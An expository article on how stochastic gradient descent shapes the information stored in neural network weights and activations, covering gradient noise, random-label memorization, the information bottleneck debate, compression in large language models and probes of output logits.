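# What stochastic gradient descent retains and discards in a neural network's parameters

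## Training, noise and two questions about information

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard way to train a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights (or parameters). Each step of SGD computes the network's error on a random batch of training examples and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces that error. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) point out in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* that the weights are all that remains of the examples when training stops. Researchers use information theory to study how much of the data the weights still hold. Because the batches are random, the final weights also depend partly on chance, which researchers study with methods from the physics of noisy motion.

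Take a network that sorts photos into cats and dogs. For a photo x and weights w it computes a probability p(y | x; w) for each label y. The usual training error is the cross-entropy loss, the average over the n training examples of the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the recorded label:

U(w) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; w)

A photo whose recorded label gets probability 0.9 contributes 0.105 to the sum, and one whose label gets 0.01 contributes 4.6. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits.)

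Suppose one of 50,000 training photos shows a cat but is labelled "dog". A network that recognizes cats well might give "dog" a probability of about 0.01, for a loss of 4.6 nats. This adds less than a ten-thousandth of a nat to the average loss over all the photos. The photo still affects the weights strongly, because the loss on a photo changes with the log-odds of its label at a rate of 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that label. The rate is 0.99 for the mislabelled cat and 0.1 for an ordinary photo whose label gets a probability of 0.9.

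### The SGD step and its noise

One step of SGD is

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η gₖ, with gₖ = ∇U(wₖ) + ξₖ

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and gₖ is the gradient of the loss averaged over a batch of B examples. The second formula splits gₖ into the full gradient ∇U, taken over the whole training set, and the batch error ξₖ, which comes from using only B examples and averages to zero over all possible batches. With batches of 50, the mislabelled cat turns up in one batch in a thousand. On that step the batch gradient leans towards "dog" far more than the full gradient does, and on the other 999 steps it leans that way very slightly less.

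Zantedeschi and Muthuraman (2026), in *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derive the covariance of the gradient error from how the batch is sampled. For a batch of B examples, it is Σ/B, where Σ measures how much the gradients of single examples differ from one another. When the batch is drawn without repeats from a training set of n examples, the covariance is also multiplied by 1 − B/n, so the error vanishes when the batch is the whole set. For a batch of 50 photos out of 50,000, this factor reduces the covariance by 0.1%.

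To get from there to a noise level, suppose that the error is equally strong in all directions, with variance σ²/B in each. One step then displaces a weight at random with variance η²σ²/B. Small steps also cover less ground, and it takes about 1/η of them to travel a fixed stretch downhill. Over that stretch the random displacements add up to a variance of ησ²/B. Physicists write the same quantity as 2D for a particle in a warm fluid, which gives

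D = ησ²/(2B)

With η = 0.05, σ² = 4 and B = 50, D is 0.002. Halving the batch size or doubling the learning rate doubles D. In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) review the approximation behind D, which treats SGD as a diffusion process with a temperature proportional to η/B. They say the temperature interpretation holds only in special cases, such as when the noise is roughly equal in all directions. In a real network, Σ is a large matrix that changes as the weights change, and D summarizes it in one number.

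The ratio dates from 2017, when *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* gave the noise scale as η(N/B − 1), or about ηN/B. The number of examples, N, appears because the loss in that paper is a sum over examples instead of an average, and the −1 is again the finite-dataset correction. In the experiments of *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017), training behaved about the same when learning rate and batch size grew together. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (Ziyin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that this rule fails at large learning rates and at small batch sizes.

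### A landscape with two weights

If a network had only two weights, one could plot its loss as a surface, with the weights on the two horizontal axes and the loss as the height. This surface is called the loss landscape. Training moves the weights downhill on it, with some randomness in each step. A low region is called a valley, and the higher ground between two valleys is called a barrier.

Near the bottom of a valley the surface is close to a quadratic bowl. Let it be

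U = ½ (10 w₁² + 0.1 w₂²)

The valley is then steep from east to west and nearly level from north to south. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, Hᵢⱼ = ∂²U/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along the valley's principal directions, here 10 and 0.1. Moving by δ along a direction with curvature λ raises the loss by ½λδ², so shifting w₁ by 0.1 raises it by 0.05, while the same shift in w₂ raises it by 0.0005.

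Without noise, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. At a learning rate of η = 0.05, the distance halves with each step in the steep direction (w₁) and shrinks by 0.5% in the flatter one (w₂). After ten steps, w₁ has almost reached the minimum, while w₂ has covered about 5% of the distance. If the learning rate exceeds 2/λ for the largest curvature (0.2 here), each step overshoots by more than the last, and w₁ diverges.

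With noise, the weights keep jittering around the bottom of the bowl, with a variance of about D/λ in each direction. This follows from the balance equation in Zantedeschi and Muthuraman's paper if the noise is equal in all directions. For D = 0.002, the typical distance from the bottom is 0.014 in the steep direction and 0.14 in the shallow one. So w₁ is determined ten times more precisely than w₂, which is the first hint that some weights carry more information than others. The bowl also shows one way the η/B rule can fail. The exact variance for finite steps is D/λ divided by 1 − ηλ/2, which grows without limit as η approaches 2/λ, whatever the ratio of η to B.

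Real landscapes have millions of dimensions and many valleys. Lavie and colleagues report a conjecture that in very large networks the low points form wide connected regions, where many of the curvatures would be close to zero.

### Measuring information

Entropy is the average number of bits it takes to record the outcome of a random quantity with the best possible code:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

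It is 1 bit for a fair coin. Context lowers it. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that an English letter carries about 2.3 bits once one allows for patterns of up to eight letters, and about 1 bit with the patterns of whole sentences, figures that Soatto and Achille (2019), in the lecture slides *The Emergence Theory of Representation Learning*, reproduce. (This H, with a random quantity in brackets, is unrelated to the Hessian. The clash of letters is standard.)

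Mutual information is the drop in entropy of one quantity when another becomes known:

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

Suppose half of all photos show cats, and an annotator labels photos correctly nine times in ten. Our uncertainty about whether a photo shows a cat is 1 bit before we read the label and 0.469 bits after, so the label gives us 0.531 bits of information.

The KL divergence is the extra code length paid for describing outcomes from a distribution P with a code built for another distribution Q:

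KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) log (P(a)/Q(a))

The KL divergence is 0.531 bits for a 90/10 distribution and a code built for a fair coin. This matches the annotator example because mutual information is the average KL divergence from the old beliefs to the new ones. The order of the two distributions matters, since fair coin flips in a code built for 90/10 need 0.737 extra bits each.

The KL divergence also applies to distributions over weights. For two bell curves of the same width s with centres a distance d apart, it is d²/(2s²), or 2 nats when the centres are two widths apart. This formula converts the distance between two weight settings into nats, but only once a width has been chosen. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (Balsubramani, 2026) bases a theory of SGD on this conversion, treating the current weights as the centre of such a bell curve and a training step as a Bayesian update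 that moves the centre.

The Fisher information matrix F answers how much the network's output probabilities change when the weights move slightly. Its definition is

F = E[∇log p(y | x; w) ∇log p(y | x; w)ᵀ]

where the inputs x come from the data and the labels y from the network's own predictions. The recorded labels play no part except through the weights. A small change δ in the weights shifts the output distribution by a KL divergence of about ½ δᵀFδ. (Achille and colleagues give this without the ½.) For a network with a single weight w that assigns "dog" the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), the Fisher information is p(1 − p). At w = 0 that is 0.25, and a nudge of 0.1 shifts the output by 0.00125 nats. At p = 0.99 it is only 0.0099, because a confident prediction hardly responds to a nudge.

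In this tiny example the Fisher information equals the second derivative of the loss. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman state that, more generally, the Hessian H, the Fisher matrix F and the per-example gradient covariance Σ are equal at the best weights if the loss is a negative log-likelihood and the model can represent the true distribution. A real network trained on a finite dataset meets that condition only roughly. Many authors use F in place of H anyway, partly because F, unlike H, is never negative in any direction.

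### What the weights keep and what the activations keep

"The information in a network" can mean two things. I(S;w) is the information that the weights w contain about the training set S. I(X;Z) is the information that the activations Z, the outputs of the inner layers, contain about the photo X currently going through the network. Achille and colleagues distinguish the two by time, with the weights representing past data and the activations representing future data.

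Go back to the mislabelled cat. If training drives the loss on it close to zero, the network now outputs "dog" for that photo, and no general rule about cats produces this. The weights must hold something specific to the one image. If exactly one label in the set is wrong, naming the photo takes log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits. Now send in a new photo, of a cat on a sofa. The sofa affects the pixels but has no bearing on the answer, which makes it what Achille and colleagues call a nuisance. The later layers may produce almost the same activations for this cat on a lawn, and in that case they have discarded the background. The same network can do both, storing an accident of its training set and ignoring an accident of the new picture. (If most of the cats in the data sat on sofas, the sofa would help to predict the label and would no longer count as a nuisance.)

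How much information a network's weights contain about the training set doesn't determine how much its activations contain about the input, or vice versa. An untrained network's random weights contain no information about any training set, yet its activations may preserve every detail of the input. A trained network could memorize thousands of labels and still output only "cat" or "dog", which gives at most 1 bit of information about the photo.

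Soatto and Achille list insensitivity to nuisances among the desirable properties of a representation. Whether ordinary training produces it is an empirical question. The information bottleneck theory is a well-known claim that it does, but the theory concerns only the activations. I(X;Z) and I(S;w) are also hard to measure directly. A trained network is deterministic, so for continuous inputs I(X;Z) is either infinite or dependent on how one adds noise or rounds. I(S;w) requires a probability distribution over S and w, but one training run gives only a single value of each.

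### The random-label puzzle

Interest in what weights store grew after a 2016 experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, with a random one. They then trained standard networks on the relabelled images using SGD, with the learning-rate schedule unchanged. The results below are for training without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or randomly cropped copies of the images.

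| Network | Weights | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | true | 100% | 76.07% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three-layer perceptron | 1,735,178 | true | 100% | 52.39% |
| Three-layer perceptron | 1,735,178 | random | 100% | 10.48% |

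Random labels give a network nothing to learn that would carry over to new images, so test accuracy stays at 10%, the same as guessing. The networks still fitted the training set, in only a small multiple of the usual time. They also fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, which has over a million images and a thousand classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only a fraction of the CIFAR-10 labels, the network still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the fraction. As in the example of the mislabelled cat, the network learned the real pattern and stored the exceptions as well.

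Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why this was puzzling. Classical learning theory guarantees that training error is a good guide to error on new data if the set of functions the method can produce is limited enough. A network with 1.6 million weights and 50,000 training examples looks far too flexible for that guarantee to apply. SGD doesn't limit the network to a small, simple subset of those functions in practice, since the same SGD also reached functions that fit random labels. Explicit restraints don't explain the good results either, since switching on both weight decay and random crops raised the Inception network's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

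The failure is easy to see when one label in ten is randomly flipped, in both the training data and new data. No classifier can then be wrong less than 10% of the time on new labels. A network that fits its training set perfectly therefore has a gap of at least 10 percentage points between its training error and its error on new data, however large the training set, and no general guarantee can put the gap lower.

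The two Inception runs differ only in their labels, so whatever explains the difference in test accuracy must depend on the data. A natural candidate is some property of the particular weights that training found, and many proposals call that property simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of functions, and that a single function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. This objection is weaker against code length when the code is fixed before the data arrive, because the PAC-Bayes bound then relates code length to test error, although a valid bound can still be too loose to explain anything.

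Fifty thousand random CIFAR-10 labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information. A network that reproduces them all from the images must hold at least that much in its weights, or about a tenth of a bit per weight. True labels can take less, since one rule covers many photos. Both Inception networks take up 53 million bits at 32 bits per weight, so their storage size does not reveal this difference.

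## Do networks compress their inputs? The information bottleneck dispute

The random-label experiments concern what a network stores in its weights. The information bottleneck theory, the best-known information-theoretic account of why networks generalize, is about the activations instead. According to the theory, a network first learns to predict its labels (the fitting phase) and then slowly discards the details of its inputs that don't help with the prediction (the compression phase). Its proponents say that the noise in SGD causes the compression, and that the compression is why the network succeeds on new data. Few people dispute the fitting phase, but researchers have argued about the other claims since 2018.

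### The bottleneck objective

The underlying idea dates from 1999, when Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed a rule for what a summary of some data should keep. Let X be the input, Y the label to predict, and Z a summary computed from X, possibly with some randomness. The best summary minimizes

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

where β is the number of bits about the input that one would pay for one bit about the label.

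Suppose photos X come in four equally common kinds, showing a cat or a dog on a sofa or a lawn, and Y is the animal. A summary Z that records both the animal and the place has I(X;Z) = 2 bits and I(Z;Y) = 1 bit, so I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y) is 2 − β. Recording only the animal gives 1 − β, and recording nothing gives 0. The animal-only summary has the lowest value if β is above 1, and the empty summary does if β is below 1. Recording the place adds 1 bit whatever β is, so the best summary leaves it out.

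Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied this rule to neural networks by treating each layer as a summary Z. Each layer is then a point in the "information plane", which plots I(X;Z) horizontally and I(Z;Y) vertically. The best trade-offs for all values of β form a curve in this plane, and no summary can lie above it. Since each layer computes its output from the layer before, the data processing inequality implies that a deeper layer can't contain more information about X or Y than an earlier one.

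Tishby and Zaslavsky concluded that compression is necessary for generalization. They started from a bound on how far the label information measured on n examples can differ from its true value. For a summary Z with K possible values and |Y| possible labels, the bound is of order K|Y|/√n. They then replaced K by 2 to the power I(X;Z), so each bit that a layer drops halves the bound, as would using four times as many examples. But the bound is only an upper limit on the error, and a network can generalize well even when the limit is high. The argument can therefore show that compression is helpful, but not that it is necessary.

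### The 2017 experiment

The claim that training has phases came two years later. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) tracked a network's layers through the information plane on a problem small enough to enumerate. Each input has 12 bits, one for each of 12 points on a sphere, which gives 4,096 possible inputs, all equally likely. The label depends only on features of the input that stay the same when the sphere rotates. Grouping inputs that are rotations of each other gives 64 groups, so a network needs to keep at most 6 of the 12 bits of information. The label is slightly random, but the input still provides 0.99 bits of information about it.

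The networks had up to seven fully connected layers, with widths of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2. Their neurons used the tanh function, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. To calculate the information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin each neuron's output fell into. A layer's list of bin numbers served as Z, and they computed I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) over all 4,096 inputs. They repeated this for 50 networks with different initial weights and training samples.

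When the networks trained on 85% of the inputs, the layers gained information about the label, I(Z;Y), during the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training set). Their information about the input, I(X;Z), then fell for thousands of epochs, while I(Z;Y) mostly continued to rise. I(Z;Y) is calculated over all the inputs, so a rise means better predictions on unseen ones too. The training procedure did not explicitly favour simple representations.

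Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby explained the compression by a change in the gradients during training. Until about epoch 350, the average gradient was much larger than its fluctuations from batch to batch. After that, the fluctuations dominated. They argued that the weights then diffuse at random among values that keep the training error low, which maximizes the entropy of the weights and in turn minimizes I(X;Z).

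The same argument gives a reason for having many layers. If the time diffusion takes to remove information grows exponentially with the amount removed, dividing the removal among several layers is faster. Removing 6 nats at once would take e⁶, or about 403 units of time, while three layers removing 2 nats each would need only 3e², or about 22. In the experiments, networks with six hidden layers had all the label information at their output within 400 epochs, while networks with one hidden layer still did poorly after 10,000.

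The step from weights to activations is weak, however. High entropy in the weights means that different training runs end with very different weights. I(X;Z) describes what a single network does with different inputs, and even a randomly chosen network may preserve the information in its inputs well. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby themselves observe that random weights keep most of the information in the lower layers.

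They also ran the experiment with only 5% of the inputs as training data. The networks compressed again, but this time the compression phase reduced the label information, and the paper attributes most of the overfitting to compression.

### Bins and growing weights

A single neuron shows how much the measured information depends on the bins. Suppose it computes z = tanh(wx) for four equally likely inputs, −2, −1, 1 and 2. For every positive w, the four outputs differ, so the output determines the input and the exact value of I(X;Z) is 2 bits. To bin the outputs, we divide the range from −1 to 1 into four bins of width 0.5. The bin number is a function of the input, so the information it contains about the input equals its entropy. The table compares these fixed bins with two kinds that adapt to the outputs.

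| w | Outputs | Fixed bins of width 0.5 | Four equal bins over the current range | Bins with one output each | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ±0.100, ±0.197 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 0.3 | ±0.291, ±0.537 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 2 | ±0.964, ±0.999 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits | 2 bits |

With fixed bins, the neuron appears to go through a fitting phase and then a compression phase as its weight grows. At w = 0.1, all four outputs are close to zero and fall into the two middle bins. At w = 0.3, the larger outputs are in the outer bins, and at w = 2 all four are. The information reaches 2 bits only for w between 0.275 and 0.549. The adaptive bins show no change in information for the same neuron, but they differ in the amount they give.

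Saxe, Bansal and colleagues analyse nearly the same model in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), the journal version of a 2018 conference paper. They use a bell-shaped distribution of inputs and 30 bins. As the weight grows, the binned information rises and then falls towards 1 bit, with almost every output ending up in one of the two outermost bins. The weights did grow considerably during training in the 2017 experiment.

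If this causes the compression, it should disappear when the neurons have no upper limit on their output. The most common neuron of this kind is the ReLU, which computes max(0, wx). In the four-input example it maps −2 and −1 to zero, so it can't keep more than 1.5 bits. With bins of width 0.5, the information it keeps never falls as w grows, rising from 0 bits at w = 0.1 to 0.81 bits at w = 0.3 and staying at 1.5 bits from w = 0.5 onwards.

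Saxe and colleagues found the same in full networks. They first reproduced the two phases with tanh neurons, using the original code. When they switched to ReLU neurons, with 100 bins between the smallest and largest activation over the whole of training, the information about the input rose steadily in every ReLU layer. They also trained larger networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and estimated the information without bins. The tanh network compressed, but the ReLU network compressed only in its last layer, which used sigmoid neurons that saturate like tanh.

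A defender of the theory can object that activations early in training are small compared with the largest value of the whole run, so they occupy only a few of the 100 bins. The measured information will then tend to rise as the activations spread out. Estimators that adapt to the current activations avoid this problem, but their results depend on how they adapt, as the table shows.

Other groups have since reported compression in ReLU networks, as reviewed in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026). Gabrié and colleagues found in 2019 that ReLU networks can compress if part of the input is irrelevant to the task. In 2023, Wickstrøm and colleagues used another estimator and reported both phases in VGG16, a 16-layer image network. Geiger surveyed such studies and concluded that the choice of estimator strongly affects the results.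 Neither the strong version of the criticism, that only saturating neurons ever show compression, nor the claim that every network goes through a compression phase has held up.

### Infinite or constant information

A more basic problem than the choice of bins is that an ordinary trained network is deterministic. As a result, I(X;Z) is infinite if the inputs vary continuously and the neurons are tanh or sigmoid. If there are finitely many inputs, I(X;Z) equals the entropy of the input for practically every choice of weights, because no two inputs give exactly the same activations. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain this in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, and credit earlier work by Amjad and Geiger among others.

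In the 2017 experiment, that entropy is 12 bits. The mutual information between the input and each tanh layer is therefore exactly 12 bits before, during and after training. This is true even for narrow layers, since a few real numbers can encode any amount of detail in their later decimals. Goldfeld and colleagues recalculated the curves with smaller and smaller bins and found that they approach a flat line at 8.3 nats, which is 12 bits. The rise and fall measured in the original study can't have been a change in the mutual information.

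Saxe and colleagues make the related point that any finite value depends on an assumption about noise, because putting outputs into bins amounts to blurring them. Two networks that compute the same function can react differently to the same blur. Suppose a linear network multiplies its input by a and then divides the result by a, so that the output equals the input. If the input has variance 1 and one adds noise of variance 1 in the middle, I(X;Z) is ½ log₂(1 + a²). That is 0.5 bits for a = 1 and 3.3 bits for a = 10. Without the added noise, the two networks make identical predictions on every input, so the difference in information says nothing about how well they generalize. (Treating the weights as the random quantity, as Achille and Soatto do, may avoid this difficulty, and their theory includes a bound that links the weights back to the activations.)

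Making the bins part of the network avoids the estimation problem. In 2021 Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen trained quantized networks, whose activations can take only a limited set of values, so I(X;Z) is finite and can be computed exactly. They observed a fitting phase in all layers. The output layer compressed in every experiment, but the hidden layers compressed only with some activation functions. The compression in the original study was therefore not just an artifact of the estimator, but the critics were right that some networks don't show it.

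### Noisy networks and clustering

Goldfeld and colleagues instead added random noise to the output of every hidden neuron, both during and after training, so that fine differences between activations really are lost. I(X;Z) then measures how well the later layers could distinguish the inputs.

This matters only if the noisy networks resemble ordinary ones. On MNIST, an ordinary network made 50 errors on the validation images. A noisy one made 50 errors when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, 51 at 0.1, 86 at 0.2 and about 2,200 at 0.5. When the noise was small, the activations also stayed similar to the ordinary network's.

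The estimation takes a lot of computation. For one of their plots, the theoretical guarantee required 4 billion samples to keep the error within 10% of the vertical scale. They used 4 million after checking that more samples didn't change the result.

An example from their paper shows why the information can fall. A single noisy tanh neuron receives four inputs, of which −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class and 3 to the other. While the four outputs are far apart compared with the noise, the neuron transmits 2 bits of information about the input. To separate the classes, training pushes the outputs for −3, −1 and 1 towards −1. Once these outputs are so close that the noise makes them indistinguishable, the neuron transmits only whether the input was 3, which is 0.81 bits of information.

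Goldfeld and colleagues use the term "clustering" for the way activations for inputs of the same class move closer together. In their noisy networks, I(X;Z) fell in some cases and not in others, but it always followed the degree of clustering. They also found clusters in ordinary, deterministic networks and showed that the binned quantity from the earlier studies measures clustering.

This is probably the best reading of the 2017 result. The networks' activations for inputs of the same class did become more alike, as the plots suggest, but no information was lost in Shannon's sense. Activations can cluster without becoming identical. The activations for two cat photos can differ only in the fourth decimal, too small a difference to show up in a 30-bin histogram, but a later layer with large weights could still amplify it.

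### SGD noise and generalization

The claim about SGD noise is easier to test, because training on the whole dataset at every step removes the noise. Saxe and colleagues trained their networks this way and found about as much compression as with SGD. They also found that the gradients change from mostly signal to mostly noise even in networks that don't compress. The diffusion of the weights therefore isn't needed for compression and doesn't guarantee it, though whether SGD behaves like diffusion is a separate question. Saturating neurons are a simpler explanation here, because their weights grow with or without noise.

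Saxe and colleagues studied generalization in networks of linear neurons, for which they could calculate the mutual information exactly under an assumed level of noise. These networks didn't compress during training, and some still generalized well. The researchers also found cases of compression without good generalization. Goldfeld and colleagues likewise report evidence that compression and generalization may not be causally related. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) proves a weaker version of the original claim, that controlling I(X;Z) is one way to control a network's performance but not a necessary one.

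A network can discard the irrelevant part of its input without compressing the input as a whole. Saxe and colleagues showed this by training networks on inputs that were only partly relevant to the task. Information about the irrelevant part fell during training, but total information about the input could still rise because the networks were gaining information about the relevant part. The same would happen in a network that learned to ignore the sofa in photos of cats while distinguishing more kinds of cats. In the experiments, the networks lost the irrelevant information while they were fitting the labels, and no separate compression phase followed.

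The total I(X;Z) is therefore a poor test of whether a network discards irrelevant detail. Measuring the relevant and irrelevant parts separately is a better test, but it requires knowing which parts are relevant.

### Compression in language models

Most of these experiments used small networks and many passes over the same data. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, looked for the two phases in large language models, which are trained to predict text, often with only one pass over each document. They mainly studied OLMo2, a family of open models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters, whose developers published versions saved during training. Every layer produces a long vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the analysis uses these vectors as Z.

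Sorting each neuron's output into bins would take too much memory at this scale, so Conklin and colleagues used a method called the soft-entropy estimator. It works as follows:

1. Scale each vector z to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
2. Choose 100 random directions r₁, …, r₁₀₀ as reference points.
3. Give reference point i a share of the vector proportional to exp(cos(z, rᵢ)/ε), so that the shares add up to 1 and the nearest reference points get the most.
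4. Average the shares over all the vectors in a layer and compute the entropy of the result.
5. Do the same for the vectors that belong to one particular input x, average these entropies over the inputs, and subtract.

This difference estimates I(X;Z) for the layer. Conklin and colleagues divide it by log 100, the largest possible entropy, and average over the layers. The constant ε sets how soft the assignment is. It has to shrink as the vectors gain dimensions, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost all nearly at right angles. For the 5,120-dimensional vectors of the 32-billion-parameter model, their approximate formula gives ε = 0.0046, about a third of the typical cosine between two random directions.

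Suppose there are two reference points, and every "cat" vector has shares of 0.9 and 0.1, every "dog" vector has shares of 0.1 and 0.9, and both words are equally common. The calculation is the same as for the annotator who is right nine times in ten, so the estimate is 0.531 bits, even though the two vectors differ and identify the word with certainty. Like the bins, the estimator measures how tightly the vectors cluster at a chosen resolution. With 100 reference points, its estimate cannot exceed log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, per layer. The highest value for current-token information that Conklin and colleagues found in any finished model was 0.15 on their scale, or about 1 bit. For comparison, a vocabulary of 50,000 equally common tokens would have an entropy of 15.6 bits.

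One must also decide what counts as the input. For a language model, X is all the preceding text, and most long passages occur only once, so one can't collect several vectors for the same x. Conklin and colleagues handle this with "back-off", cutting the context down to the last one, two, three or four tokens. With two tokens, for instance, they group all the vectors for "sat" that come directly after "cat". They treat the output Y the same way, using the text that follows. The estimates are reliable up to three tokens, but four-token sequences are often too rare.

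In the 7-billion-parameter model, both I(X;Z) and I(Y;Z) rose early in training. I(X;Z) then fell, at about the time the prediction error began to level off. The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path. The 1-billion-parameter model went through the first phase but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the supposed optimum. With contexts of three or four tokens, even the 7-billion-parameter model lost information about the output as well as the input during the second phase, which the original theory does not describe. Conklin and colleagues suspect this happens because the text before and after a given point comes from the same distribution, so a model can hardly compress one without the other.

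Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain size to compress its data, but their results for other models are mixed. The 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 behaved much like the smallest OLMo2. In the older Pythia family, the 1.4-billion-parameter model showed both phases, but the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training. They point out that Pythia trained on about 300 billion tokens, 7.5% of what the smallest OLMo2 received, so the larger model may not have trained long enough to compress. That is plausible, but with so few model families it is hard to separate the effect of size from that of the data.

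#### How close to optimal?

The paper describes the models as close to optimally compressed. Conklin and colleagues measure this with the ratio I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z), which equals 1 on the line I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z). They call this line the bound, but acknowledge that it is generally looser than the true bottleneck curve. They tried to compute the true curve numerically, but succeeded only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens.

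The difference can be large when the output is hard to predict. If the labels on the four kinds of photo are wrong one time in ten, recording only the animal is still the most compact way to keep everything the photo reveals about the label. That summary contains 1 bit about the photo and 0.531 bits about the label, so its ratio is 0.53 even though it lies exactly on the true curve. No summary of these photos could reach a ratio above 0.64. The ratio therefore depends on both how much unnecessary detail a model keeps and how unpredictable its task is. In Conklin and colleagues' comparison of finished models, all the models process the same text, so it is more reasonable to compare their ratios with one another than to treat a single ratio as a distance from the optimum.

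Back-off also removes the guarantee that I(Y;Z) can't exceed I(X;Z). This bound holds if X contains everything that Z depends on, but when X is only the last token, Z also depends on the earlier text. Some of the four-token estimates violate the bound, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to noise from sparse data.

They then compared the ratio with the average score on six benchmarks for 47 open models. The rank correlation was 0.52, which accounts for about 27% of the variation in rank. I(X;Z) alone had a correlation of −0.38, so models with less information about the current token tended to do better, and I(Y;Z) alone had practically none (0.08). The ratio did not predict performance on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions (0.07). The information that the vectors contain about which of two answers people prefer was a better predictor than compression, with a correlation of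 0.76.

These models differ in size, training data and method, any of which could affect both the ratio and the scores. The study doesn't vary the amount of compression while keeping the rest fixed, so it doesn't test whether compression itself improves a model. It also doesn't test whether SGD noise causes the compression.

### What late layers and outputs still reveal

Another approach is to try to reconstruct the input from the activations. This avoids the problem of infinite information because the result depends on what a particular decoder can recover.

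Spiridonov and colleagues did this for nine image networks trained on ImageNet. For each convolutional layer, they trained a linear decoder to reconstruct small patches of the layer's own input from the layer's output, and they report the share of the variance that the decoder recovers. Among layers whose filters cover more than one position, this share fell in seven of the networks from nearly 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last. In MobileNetV2 it fell only to 66%, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose again to 79% in the last layer. These figures are lower limits, because better decoders recovered more from the layers that reduce their input to fewer numbers.

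Much of the decline comes from the architecture. A layer that has to squeeze a varied input into few output channels will lose detail whatever its weights are, and this squeeze was a strong predictor of recoverability in all the networks. To isolate the effect of training, Spiridonov and colleagues compared each trained layer with a random one of the same shape. If training always compressed, the trained layers would consistently retain less, but the difference varied between architectures. (The method tests one layer at a time, so it doesn't show how much of the original image survives at the end.)

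In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) looked at the final output, where one would expect compression to be strongest. They showed three vision-language models a picture and asked a question about it, such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?", to be answered in one word. A yes or no contains at most 1 bit, but the model produces it by computing a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Fedzechkina and colleagues trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to predict properties of the picture from the model's hidden layers or from its highest logits. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-11B on computer-generated scenes. The first three columns of results show the probe's accuracy for the object in the question, and the last shows its average error in estimating the number of other objects.

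| What the probe receives | Colour | Shape | Size | Error in number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 12% | 33% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Best hidden layer | 78% | 100% | 83% | 0.73 |
| Top 2 logits | 14% | 37% | 55% | 1.78 |
| Top 30–40 logits | 60% | 90% | 67% | 1.40 |
| Top 500–600 logits | 78% | 100% | 81% | 0.88 |
| Only the 20 highest logits of each answer | 36% | 62% | 66% | 1.59 |

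The two highest logits, in practice those for "yes" and "no", reveal little beyond the answer. With a few hundred logits, though, the probe does almost as well as with the hidden layers. Some of this information was already in the question, such as the colour in "blue sphere". But the probes also recovered properties of the object that the question didn't mention, and no question was about the number of other objects. The result was similar for ordinary photographs. When the question was about something else, a probe on the hidden layers was 93% accurate at detecting whether a photo contained a person. Accuracy was 90% with several hundred logits, but only 58% with just the 20 highest for each answer.

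The last row of the table matters for privacy because many commercial services let users see the top 20 logits. On the generated scenes, probes needed about 5,000 queries to approach their best performance but beat chance with as few as 100.

A successful probe shows that information is available in the activations, not that the model uses it. It does show that these models don't reduce an image to the answer before they produce their output. This is consistent with the clustering in Conklin and colleagues' study, since a probe can detect small differences between vectors that an estimator with 100 reference points misses. Fedzechkina and colleagues also question what the target Y should be for a general-purpose model. The next question might be about the sofa, and a model that had discarded that information could not answer.

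## Measuring the information in the weights

The random-label experiments did not determine how much information a network's weights contain about its training data. Neither the storage size of the weights nor Shannon's mutual information measures this for a single training run. Writing the weights out exactly wouldn't help either, because each is a real number with infinitely many digits.

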